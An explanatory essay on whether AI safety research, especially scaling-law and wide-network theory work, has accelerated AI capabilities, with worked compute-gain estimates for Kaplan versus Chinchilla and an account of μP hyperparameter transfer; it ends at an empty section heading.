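# Has safety research aimed at understanding AI systems sped up AI capabilities?

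## What would count as a measurable speed-up

Some research on neural networks aims to explain how a network learns, or what it computes after training, rather than to improve it. Much AI safety work is of this kind, because people who want to check or correct an AI system want to know what goes on inside it. Critics, including some safety researchers, worry that the same knowledge helps developers build stronger models sooner, leaving less time to make those models safe.

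The worry concerns three fields. Interpretability studies what a trained network represents and computes internally. Deep learning theory looks for mathematical laws that describe training and the networks it produces. Scaling analysis measures how performance changes as developers use larger models, more data or more computation, and fits formulas, called scaling laws, to the results. These fields overlap. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts scaling laws as one strand of theory, though it compares interpretability to biology and theory to physics.

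Both sides of the dispute could cite the paper by Simon and colleagues. They give safety as one reason to want a theory, since it is hard to regulate a technology that nobody can describe clearly. They also give practical reasons: better performance from the same computation and data, faster training, and less tuning of settings. They think theory has begun to deliver some of this, but concede that it still plays little part in everyday practice, where most methods come from trial and error.

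People who hold a strong form of the worry argue that understanding a network well enough to control it is nearly the same as understanding it well enough to build a better one, just as the same physics is used to build both reactors and bombs. The usual reply is that many people already try to make training more effective and find it hard, so someone who isn't trying will seldom do it by accident. Both arguments are plausible, but we can't tell from either how large the effect has been.

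Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, use the term "capabilities externality" for an unplanned rise in general capabilities that results from safety research. General capabilities here means accuracy, reasoning and decision-making on ordinary tasks. A researcher trying to improve a safety score, such as a model's ability to flag unusual inputs, might raise only that score or might raise general capabilities too. Making a model more truthful can have this side effect, because it partly involves making the model more accurate. Training on users' preferences can as well, because users prefer smarter models. Hendrycks and Mazeika do not call capabilities bad in themselves, but they ask researchers to measure both safety and general capabilities, for instance by reporting accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, next to the safety score.

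That check works when the research produces a model, but an explanation can't be run on ImageNet. If a paper on the inner workings of a network speeds up AI, it does so indirectly, when somebody reads it, designs a new component and trains a model with it, perhaps years later and in another organisation. The term therefore has to be slightly broader, covering any improvement in what AI systems can do that arises as a side effect of research done for another purpose, whoever makes the improvement. Measuring this requires a unit for the improvement and a way to trace it back to the research.

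### Some vocabulary of training

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it learns by predicting the next one. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers, often billions, that determine the prediction. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens in the text. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of ln 8, or about 2.1. A lower loss is better, but it cannot reach zero because text is never wholly predictable.

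Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out the gradient, the direction in which a change of the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters the opposite way:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Training wastes computation if the steps are too short and becomes unstable if they are too long. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that developers choose rather than one learned during training.

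Training compute, $C$, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. A common approximation is $C \approx 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. For each token, each parameter requires roughly two operations for the prediction and four for the gradient. A model with 2 billion parameters trained on 50 billion tokens therefore needs about 6×10²⁰ FLOP.

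Most current language models are transformers. For each token position, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that runs through all the layers. Each component reads from the stream and adds its output back, so the stream at any point is the sum of what earlier components contributed. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head gives the current and earlier tokens weights that add up to one, and brings in a mixture of information from them in those proportions. Feed-forward layers then process each position separately.

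An ablation is an experiment that removes or reverts one component to measure what it contributes. Interpretability researchers ablate parts of a finished model, for example by switching off an attention head to see which behaviour disappears. Researchers who study training instead retrain the model without a particular design change and measure how much more compute it needs to reach the same loss. Measuring the compute saved by a design change requires retraining, because switching off a head can only show what the head does in that model.

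### Compute-equivalent gain

A ten-point gain on a mathematics test is hard to compare with a ten-point gain on a general-knowledge quiz. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) therefore convert every improvement into training compute. They measure the performance of two models with the same training compute $C$, only one of which uses the new method. They then estimate how much training compute $C'$ a model without the method would need to match the one with it. The compute-equivalent gain is $C'/C$.

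*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same ratio as a reduction in compute. If the old method uses compute $C$ and the gain is $f$, the new method matches it with $C/f$. Suppose the old method needs 6×10²⁰ FLOP to reach some loss and the new one needs 4×10²⁰. The gain is 1.5, and training the model with 2 billion parameters can stop after about 33 billion tokens instead of 50 billion.

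A gain of that size corresponds to a very small difference in loss. Over a wide range, loss falls with compute roughly as $L \propto C^{-\alpha}$, and *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of $\alpha$ as low as 0.05. The paper notes that at that value, a 2% change in loss can mean a 40% change in estimated compute. The 40% is a first-order approximation, and the exact figure for a 2% drop in loss is about 50% ($0.98^{-20} \approx 1.5$).

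A slightly bad learning rate for the old method is enough to produce the new method's entire apparent speed-up. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in research on optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into updates to a model's weights. Many papers had compared their new optimizer with a widely copied older recipe. Retuning only the learning rate in that recipe made training up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters, which matches the speed-up claimed for several of the new optimizers.

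The measure counts operations, so it also misses useful changes that leave the number of operations the same. Gundlach and colleagues mention FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention, and changes that mostly keep training stable. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) suggest that recent changes in model design mainly made it possible to use very large amounts of compute. A gain close to 1 is therefore weak evidence that a change did not matter.

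Conversely, a huge gain on one test may mean little elsewhere. Davidson and colleagues estimated a ratio above 3,900 for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early method for training a model on human feedback, on following instructions, but found no gain on many other language tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists qualitatively new capabilities among the possible effects of better algorithms. The old method may be unable to match such a capability with any amount of compute, in which case the ratio is undefined.

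### From a factor to months

A factor of 1.5 means more to most people as a stretch of time. The conversion needs a rate at which algorithms improve anyway. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated one from more than 200 evaluations of language models between 2012 and 2023. They fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each token becomes more effective with every passing year, and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14. If efficiency doubles every $T$ months, a gain of $f$ is worth

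$$T \log_2 f \text{ months,}$$

and for a gain of 1.5 that is 8 × 0.585, or about 4.7 months. The ends of the interval give 2.9 and 8.2.

The eight-month figure describes past progress, and newer estimates vary widely around it. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 paper, now gives a best guess of 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. His guess includes gains from data quality and from training after the main run, and he calls the evidence for it shoddy. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, combines four estimates into about 2.5× a year, focusing mainly on the compute needed to run models, and notes that the sources differ by an order of magnitude. Patel and Han trained small models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and found gains of 1.24×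 a year from the recipes alone and 1.57× from recipes and data together. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, so these figures exclude any gain that appears only in large models.

A speed-up can also be compared with growth in compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, so a developer on that trend gets 1.5× as much compute from bigger budgets in about three months.

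| Yardstick | Growth per year | What a gain of 1.5 is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | 4.7 months |
| Epoch AI, best guess for 2026 | 10× (2× to 50×) | 2.1 months (7.0 to 1.2) |
| Tadepalli, pooled estimate | 2.5× | 5.3 months |
| Patel and Han, recipes and data | 1.57× | 11 months |
| Patel and Han, recipes only | 1.24× | 23 months |
| Epoch AI, growth of training compute | 5× | 3.0 months |

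The same saving converts to anywhere from five weeks to almost two years, so the factor itself is safer to compare between cases. Ho's current guess probably suits frontier training best, because it is recent and covers all of training. It puts a gain of 1.5 at about two months. Any single improvement saves less time when the rest of the field moves faster. A developer who adopts the method moves ahead once by the months saved and then, other things equal, continues at the old pace.

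### Purpose, source, size and timing

A well-measured gain of 1.5 is not enough to show that safety research sped anything up. That depends on whether the researchers did the work for safety, whether the improvement came from that work, how much the improvement saved, and how much later it would have come otherwise. A case can fail on any one of these even if it does well on the others.

Many of the best-known candidates do not meet the purpose criterion. Much of the research that plausibly made training cheaper was done for reasons unrelated to safety, by people who wanted to plan large training runs or who found the mathematics interesting. These cases are still relevant, because an explanation is equally useful to an engineer whatever motivated the research. If a theory developed out of curiosity made training cheaper, a similar theory from a safety team could have done the same. But these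 cases do not show that safety research has in fact done so.

Citations don't reliably identify the source of an improvement, because researchers also cite earlier work as background, out of courtesy, or because it explains afterwards why their design works. Simon and colleagues recall that engineers built steam engines before there was a thermodynamics to explain them. Researchers may likewise find a neural network component by trial and error and develop a theory of it later. An ablation can show that the component works, but not where the idea came from. Dates and the designers' own accounts of their reasoning help. The best evidence would be an explanation that came before the improvement and identified one particular change, which then worked where similar changes did not.

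A speed-up measured on small models can shrink on larger ones. Wen and colleagues compared ten newer optimizers with AdamW, the long-standing default, after carefully tuning all of them. The advantage of the best ones fell from 1.4× for models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1× for models with 1.2 billion. Measured against a doubling time of eight months, that is a drop from 3.9 months of progress to 1.1. Qiu and colleagues replied with experiments in which the gain stayed near 1.4× from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, provided that the learning rate and other settings were scaled correctly with model size. With incorrect scaling, the gain quickly vanished. So some gains disappear because of tuning errors, but frontier models are far larger than any tested in these experiments.

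The gain from a method can also grow with compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the hypothetical case of a method with a 2× gain at 10¹⁵ FLOP and a 1,000× gain at 10²⁵. Gundlach and colleagues argue that a few scale-dependent changes account for most of the historical progress, and they therefore treat the gain as a function of compute, $f(C)$. A reported gain is incomplete unless it includes the compute scale of the measurement.

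Timing is the hardest of the four to settle, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the paper. If another group would have found the same method six months later, the paper gave developers the saving only six months early. Its lasting effect is whatever they built in those months that they could not have built without it. A large gain may therefore have moved AI progress forward very little if the delay would have been short. The evidence is indirect: whether other groups published the same idea at about the same time, how many people were working on the problem, and how long the method's ingredients had been available. Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that work on general capabilities is far from neglected. In such a crowded field, a short delay is a sensible first guess, though an idea that required unusual mathematics or addressed a question few others were asking could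 have taken much longer to appear.

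## Scaling laws and the sizing of large language models

Scaling laws are the case in which people with safety motives were most directly involved in building large models. Between 2018 and 2020, a small group at OpenAI studied how training changes as models, datasets and compute budgets grow. The group used its results to plan GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, and several members then left to found Anthropic, an AI company with a declared focus on safety. In 2022, a team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, corrected one of the group's main results, which saved developers a lot of compute.

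### The gradient noise scale

Each training step estimates the gradient from a batch, a random sample of the dataset, and a larger batch gives a more accurate estimate. Developers like large batches because many chips can process parts of one batch at the same time, which shortens the run. Beyond some size, though, more examples improve the estimate almost not at all. In 2018 researchers were finding that limit by trial and error. They used thousands of examples per batch for image recognition and over a million for an agent that played the video game Dota 2, and nobody could explain the difference.

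McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, proposed a statistic that predicts the limit. In its simple form, the gradient noise scale is

$$B_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

where $G$ is the true gradient and $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma)$ is the variance of the gradients of single examples, summed over all parameters. With a batch of size $B$, the best progress one step can make is

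$$\Delta L = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + B_{\text{noise}}/B}.$$

If the noise scale is a million tokens, a batch of 100,000 tokens gets 9% of the maximum progress per step, a batch of a million gets 50%, and a batch of ten million gets 91%. Going from a million to ten million uses ten times the data per step for less than twice the progress. McCandlish and his co-authors tested the noise scale on tasks whose largest useful batches spanned six orders of magnitude, and it usually predicted the largest useful batch to within a factor of ten. Developers can measure the noise scale during a single run, which spares them much of the search for a good batch size.

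This result lets developers train models in less calendar time, which compute-equivalent gain does not count, but it does not reduce the number of operations. Training at the critical batch size, where the curve bends, uses twice as many examples, and so twice the compute, as the most compute-efficient run, which uses tiny batches. OpenAI's *How AI training scales* (2018), the blog post that announced the work, presented it as removing "one potential limit to further growth of AI systems".

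### Kaplan's power laws

Two of the same authors then led a much broader study. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. When only the number of parameters $N$ held performance back, or only the number of tokens $D$, the loss followed a power law:

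$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095}$$

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by $2^{-0.076}$, or about 0.95, whether the model is tiny or large. The network's shape hardly mattered, and varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly.

Since training compute is about $6ND$, a developer with a fixed budget has to trade parameters against tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best choice grows with the budget as

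$$N \propto C^{0.73} \qquad D \propto C^{0.27}.$$

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" recommended that developers with ten times the compute train a model about 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. It advised training very large models and stopping well before the loss levels off. It estimated that this needed 65% less compute than the usual practice of training a smaller model until its loss had almost levelled off, which would be a compute-equivalent gain of 2.9.

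### Chinchilla

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise at DeepMind with over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters, most of them above 500 million. They estimated the best split in three ways. They took the lowest loss that any of their training curves reached at each level of compute. They also fixed nine budgets and varied the model size within each, which gives a valley-shaped curve with the best size at the bottom. Finally, they fitted a formula to all the runs:

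$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The constant 1.69 is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. The three methods gave exponents of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 for the growth of parameters with compute, compared with 0.73 from Kaplan and colleagues. Parameters and data should therefore grow in about equal proportion, with roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

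DeepMind had recently trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla took a quarter of the compute to run. Its training also used a newer optimizer and kept a more precise copy of the weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of model size and data. In a test with models of 680 million parameters, the optimizer and precision changes alone lowered the loss.

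### One budget under both rules

Gopher's budget was 5.76×10²³ FLOP. Kaplan's full rule is $N = 1.3\times10^9 \times C_{\min}^{0.73}$, where $C_{\min}$ is the compute that a run with tiny batches would need, in units of 8.64×10¹⁹ FLOP. At the critical batch size $C_{\min}$ is half the real budget, here about 3,333 units, and the rule gives 485 billion parameters. Dividing the budget by $6N$ leaves 198 billion tokens. For the same budget, the first of Hoffmann's methods gives 67 billion parameters and 1.43 trillion tokens. Putting both into the Chinchilla formula gives these losses:

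| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Penalty for finite model | Penalty for finite data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 485 billion | 198 billion | 0.043 | 0.282 | 2.015 |
| Chinchilla | 67 billion | 1.43 trillion | 0.085 | 0.162 | 1.937 |

The difference is about 0.08, or 4% of the loss. However, the Chinchilla rule could reach a loss of 2.015 with only 9×10²² FLOP, so the gain at this scale is a factor of 6.3 in compute. The gain is much smaller on small budgets. The two rules agree at about 10²⁰ FLOP, where both give a model of roughly a billion parameters. At 10²¹ FLOP they give 4.7 and 2.9 billion parameters, and the formula predicts a difference in loss of only 0.02, a compute gain of 1.2. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a pair of models close to those two sizes, and the smaller one did better.

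No developer is known to have followed Kaplan's rule exactly. The rule gives about 310 billion parameters for GPT-3's budget, but OpenAI chose 175 billion. The saving is therefore better measured against the models developers actually trained. If the formula holds for their data, the Chinchilla rule could have matched GPT-3 with 2.6 times less compute, Gopher with 3.4 times less, and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG with 5.5 times less. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the gain from the whole change at 3.7×. At Ho and colleagues' eight-month doubling time, a gain of 3.4× equals about 14 months of progress.

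These figures depend on a formula with some weaknesses, so the direction of the result is much more certain than its exact size. For Gopher's compute budget, the formula gives a still smaller optimal model, of about 40 billion parameters. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate the fit from partly reconstructed data, challenges its confidence intervals. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent from this fit between 0.454 and 0.455 with 80% confidence, which is implausibly precise for a few hundred runs and far from the 0.49 and 0.50 that their other methods gave.

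### Why the first fit was off

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually over a run, and the loss improves as they do. Kaplan's group used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all its models. The loss partway through such a run is worse than it would be at the end of a shorter run with its own schedule, so training on less data looks less effective than it is.

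Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's law on two datasets and then corrected the suspected errors. Three corrections brought the result into line with Chinchilla: counting the compute of the model's last layer, shortening the warmup, and tuning the optimizer separately for each scale. Careful lowering of the learning rate proved inessential, so the learning rate schedule was not the main cause of the discrepancy, though it had been reasonable to suspect it.

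The warmup is the opening phase of a training run, in which the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan's group fixed it at 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. By the Chinchilla ratio, a model with 10 million parameters needs only about 200 million tokens, so its best run would have ended long before the warmup did. The fixed warmup handicapped larger models on small compute budgets, which allowed them few steps. The best model size for a small budget therefore looked smaller than it was, and the fitted line of best size against compute rose too steeply.

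The group also left embedding parameters, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, out of its parameter counts because the trends looked cleaner without them. This hardly matters in a large model like GPT-3, whose table makes up less than 1% of its parameters. But one model in the 2020 study, with two layers of width 128, had about 0.4 million ordinary parameters and 6.6 million embedding parameters.

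Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count distorts the exponent because embeddings grow in proportion to a network's width, while the other parameters grow roughly with its cube if depth increases too. If the Chinchilla rule is right, four times the compute should double both the total parameters and the tokens. In a model that consists almost entirely of embeddings, doubling the total means doubling the width, which multiplies the other parameters by eight. Someone who counts only those other parameters would measure an eightfold increase in model size and, since the tokens have also doubled, a sixteenfold increase in compute. The apparent exponent is $\log 8 / \log 16 = 0.75$, although the true one is 0.5.

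The apparent exponent falls towards 0.5 as models grow, but Kaplan's models were mostly small. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) used the Chinchilla formula to simulate 20 models across Kaplan's range of sizes. When they left out the embedding parameters, they got an exponent close to 0.73.

Part of the saving in 2022 therefore only corrected an error from 2020. Hoffmann and colleagues observed that developers had been making ever larger models while keeping the training data at around 300 billion tokens, in line with Kaplan's advice. Kaplan's estimated gain of 2.9 should not be multiplied by the gain from Chinchilla, because Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to move from small models and long training towards large models and short training, and Hoffmann and colleagues advised them to move a good part of the way back.

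### Who did the work, and why

McCandlish, Kaplan and Dario Amodei wrote the paper on the noise scale, and they wrote the 2020 paper with Tom Brown and six others. Those three and Brown later co-founded Anthropic. In *Building Anthropic*, a conversation among the co-founders that Anthropic published, one of them recalls that "the scaling work was done as part of the safety team" that Amodei had started at OpenAI. The team thought that forecasts of AI trends would help people take it and the problem of safety seriously.

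The founders also say they scaled up language models because their safety research required it. They wanted to try reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, but by their account the language models of the time were not smart enough for it.

These recollections came years later, from people whose company depends on the idea that safety and scaling belong together. Their papers from the time give scientific and practical reasons for the work. McCandlish and colleagues wanted to understand how learning scales with compute and data, and noted that knowing the right batch size in advance would be a practical advantage. The closing discussion in Kaplan and colleagues' paper covers how to train larger models faster and does not mention safety.

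Still, some evidence from the time supports the founders' account. The 2018 paper credits Paul Christiano, a safety researcher then at OpenAI, with "initial ideas". The 2020 paper thanks him again, along with Ajeya Cotra and Chris Olah, who are also known for safety work. OpenAI also argued, in a post on the growth of training compute, that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it critical to start work on safety and misuse immediately, which is the same argument from forecasting.

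Safety was probably a real motive, though it is hard to separate from the wish to build larger models. Amodei connected the two when he told Fortune (2023) why the group had left OpenAI. They believed that models would keep improving with more compute, almost without limit, and that scaling alone would not give the models good values. Hoffmann and colleagues wanted only the best model for a given compute budget.

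### The confidence to build larger models

A developer who can predict the result of a large training run has more reason to pay for one. This holds even without any saving per operation, and even if the rule for dividing compute between model size and training data is wrong. Kaplan's rule wasted compute on large runs, but the prediction that larger models would be better was correct.

The link between scaling laws and model size is well documented for GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) credits Kaplan and McCandlish with predicting that a giant model would bring continued gains, and with using scaling laws to guide the choice of model and data size. GPT-3 was ten times larger than any earlier model of its type. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) describes the effort to train GPT-3, which the same team led, as "justified in part by these results".

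The words "in part" matter because the team already believed in scale. Amodei told the investment firm a16z that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had convinced him. Anthropic dates the first suspicions to the mid-2010s, when some of its founders noticed that larger systems were consistently smarter. The scaling laws made that belief precise, and they may have mattered most for persuading others. At a GPT-3 workshop described in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), one participant said that the steady growth of capabilities felt "like a law of physics or thermodynamics". *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Anthropic researchers, said that the predictability of the loss was driving the rapid development of such models.

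By the time of GPT-4, prediction had become part of the engineering. OpenAI could not afford to tune settings on a run of that size, so it built training methods that behaved the same way at every scale. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the team fitted

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

to runs with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after the main run started, they predicted its final loss on a body of internal code, and the prediction was very accurate. From runs with at most a thousandth of the compute, they also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve most of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. Other abilities resisted prediction. On one task where earlier models had become worse with size, GPT-4 reversed the trend.

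OpenAI also calls such forecasts important for safety, because knowing a model's abilities before training can improve decisions about alignment and deployment. It can, and the same forecasts also help a company judge whether an expensive run is worth the money. Nobody has measured how much larger or earlier training runs were because of these forecasts. If they persuaded a developer to make even one run ten times larger, that increase would outweigh the entire compute saving from Chinchilla.

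### Independent precursors

Researchers had found that loss falls predictably with scale before OpenAI studied it. Papers from 2001 reported power laws between performance and the amount of data, and Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, found them in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. They worked at the Chinese technology company Baidu, and their stated aim was to advance the state of the art. They also recommended using their results to design computing systems. McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI cited this work as having addressed the same large question and thanked Hestness for comments on their draft.

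*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2019) came closer still, fitting error as a joint function of model size and data size. Academic fellowships and public research grants supported the work, which was published in September 2019, four months before Kaplan and colleagues published theirs. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the earlier paper made similar predictions but had appeared after they finished their own work. They also saw parallels between their results on dividing compute and another 2019 paper. The main new elements in 2020 were the enormous range of scales, the focus on transformers and an explicit rule for allocating a compute budget, though this rule turned out to be wrong.

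If OpenAI's safety team had never studied scaling, others would probably have published comparable laws within months. But the correct rule for dividing compute between model size and training data did not appear until March 2022, even though several companies were spending heavily on models that were too large. The earlier published rule looked authoritative and may have delayed the search for a better one.

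The largest language models grew from about 100 million parameters in mid-2018 to 17 billion in February 2020. At that pace, another tenfold increase would have taken about nine months, but GPT-3 reached that size in three. By this rough estimate, GPT-3 was about half a year ahead of the trend, though a trend based on so few models may not be meaningful. Scaling laws can explain only part of that lead, because GPT-2 had already made the team confident.

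The Baidu paper contained much of the same knowledge in 2017, but no race to build giant language models followed. The OpenAI group had a striking demonstration in GPT-2, a large budget, and authors who could act on their own results. An explanation seems to speed up development much more when the people who find it also decide what to train next.

### Scaling laws in 2025 and 2026

The Chinchilla rule gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a company that serves a model to millions of users also pays for every answer. A smaller model trained on more data makes each answer cheaper. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted this advantage of smaller models, and they estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the ideal size needs only 20% more training compute.

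Researchers also use scaling laws to judge whether a new method will keep its advantage at larger scale. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), a paper on optimizers, compares its own exponents with those in earlier work. Nearly all earlier studies that fitted a simple power law found an exponent of about 0.05. The Chinchilla formula gives about 0.15 once the part of the loss that no model can remove is subtracted. Exponents can therefore be meaningfully compared only if they come from the same kind of fit. Other work extends the approach to learning rates and batch sizes.

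The formulas are still changing. *Skaling* (2026) combines the separate exponents of the Chinchilla formula with the way Kaplan and colleagues coupled model size and data. On one large collection of runs, the new formula predicted results far from the fitted data only slightly better than Chinchilla's when both were fitted to the full set. When they were fitted to a sparser selection, Chinchilla's error was about six times as large as the new formula's. This is a considerable improvement for a developer who can afford only a few test runs before a big one.

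### Scaling laws on the four questions

Safety was one purpose of the 2018 and 2020 papers, but not of the 2022 paper, which produced the clearest reduction in compute. The gains in capabilities are unusually easy to trace to this research, because the people who fitted the scaling laws used them to plan GPT-3, and Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla to test their own rule.

For the largest models of 2020 to 2022, better allocation of compute improved efficiency by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 5.5, but the safety team deserves little of the credit. Its own rule pointed developers towards models that were too large, and for the biggest runs it may have wasted more compute than it saved. If the team sped up AI, it did so mainly by making large runs look like a safe investment. No one has measured that effect, but the timing evidence suggests a speedup of months rather than years.

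## Hyperparameter transfer and the theory of wide networks

Developers can use scaling laws to choose how large a model to train, but not which learning rate to use. They find a good rate for a small model by training it many times. They can't do this with a large model that they can afford to train only once, and the small model's settings usually don't suit the larger one. In 2022, researchers at Microsoft and OpenAI published a solution that they derived from a mathematical theory of very wide networks. It is one of the clearest examples of a theory that led to cheaper training.

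### Why the best learning rate drifts

A transformer's width, $n$, is the number of entries in its residual stream. In *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures*, Seo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers with one learning rate for all layers. The best rate fell from 0.003 at width 256 to 0.001 at width 512 and 0.0003 at width 1,024. These values are rough because they tried only a few widely spaced rates, but the narrowest model's best rate would have been about ten times too high for the widest.

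The cause is how sums grow with the number of terms. Each entry in a layer's output is a sum of $n$ products, each a weight times an input. The sum grows as $\sqrt{n}$ if the products have random signs, because they mostly cancel, and as $n$ if they tend to share a sign. Ten thousand products of size one typically add up to about 100 in the first case and up to 10,000 in the second.

A layer's initial weights are random, so its first outputs grow as $\sqrt{n}$. Updates behave differently because they depend on the inputs. If a layer receives the input $x$ and the gradient at its output is $g$, plain gradient descent changes its weights by $-\eta\, g x^{\top}$, which changes its output on a later input $x'$ by $-\eta\, g\,(x \cdot x')$. Inputs to a layer tend to resemble each other, so most of the products in $x \cdot x'$ share a sign.

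Most developers use Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size. Every parameter therefore moves by about $\eta$ per step, and an entry of the layer's output changes by about $n$ terms of size $\eta$:

$$\Delta h_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Delta W_{ij}\, x_j \approx n\,\eta$$

In a model 16 times as wide, the same learning rate changes the output 16 times as much, and training becomes unstable. Lowering the rate for the whole model fixes this, but at the low rate that a very wide model's weight matrices need, its embeddings hardly learn. A token's embedding is one row of a table, and computing it involves no sum over the width, so it moves by $\eta$ per step in a model of any width.

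### Deriving μP

Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived maximal update parametrization, or μP, in 2020 while studying what networks learn as their width goes to infinity. They wanted the entries of every internal vector to stay the same size when the model gets wider, and each update to change those entries by an amount that doesn't depend on width. These two requirements determine a rule for each kind of parameter.

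In a network of width $n$, the hidden weight matrices need initial entries of size $1/\sqrt{n}$, because $n$ random products of that size add up to about one. Their updates need entries of size $1/n$, because the products in an update share a sign, so Adam's learning rate should be proportional to $1/n$.

Embeddings and layer normalization need a learning rate that stays constant as width grows, because neither involves a sum over the width. Layer normalization rescales the vector at each position and multiplies every entry by its own learned factor.

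The output layer turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token, and its updates also need a rate proportional to $1/n$. Under μP, its weights start at size $1/n$. If they started at size $1/\sqrt{n}$, the initial scores would be the right size, but the gradient reaches the hidden layers through these same weights, so the first updates would move the hidden entries in line with them. The $n$ products of these weights and the changes in the hidden entries would then share a sign, and the scores would grow by $n \times 1/\sqrt{n} = \sqrt{n}$.

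An attention head compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from others by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the products. Developers usually divide this sum by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. That is right if queries and keys are unrelated, but training makes them correlated, so μP divides by $d$ instead.

### From width 256 to width 4,096

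Standard parametrization usually means one learning rate for the whole model, which the developer retunes at each model size. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (Kalra and Barkeshli, 2026) uses a form that already lowers every rate in proportion to $1/n$. μP differs from this form in only four ways. The table shows both sets of rules applied to a hypothetical model with four attention heads and a learning rate of 0.004 tuned at width 256.

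| Setting | Standard rule | μP rule | Width 256 | Width 4,096, standard | Width 4,096, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding learning rate | $1/n$ | constant | 0.004 | 0.00025 | 0.004 |
| Layer normalization learning rate | $1/n$ | constant | 0.004 | 0.00025 | 0.004 |
| Typical size of initial output weights | $1/\sqrt{n}$ | $1/n$ | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.0039 |
| Factor on query–key sums | $1/\sqrt{d}$ | $1/d$ | 0.125 | 0.031 | 0.0078 |

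Both sets of rules lower the learning rate of the hidden matrices to 0.00025 and the size of their initial weights from 0.0625 to 0.0156. The attention row is for heads that grow from 64 to 1,024 entries. Many developers instead add heads of the same size, which keeps the factor constant as the model widens.

### The experiments of 2022

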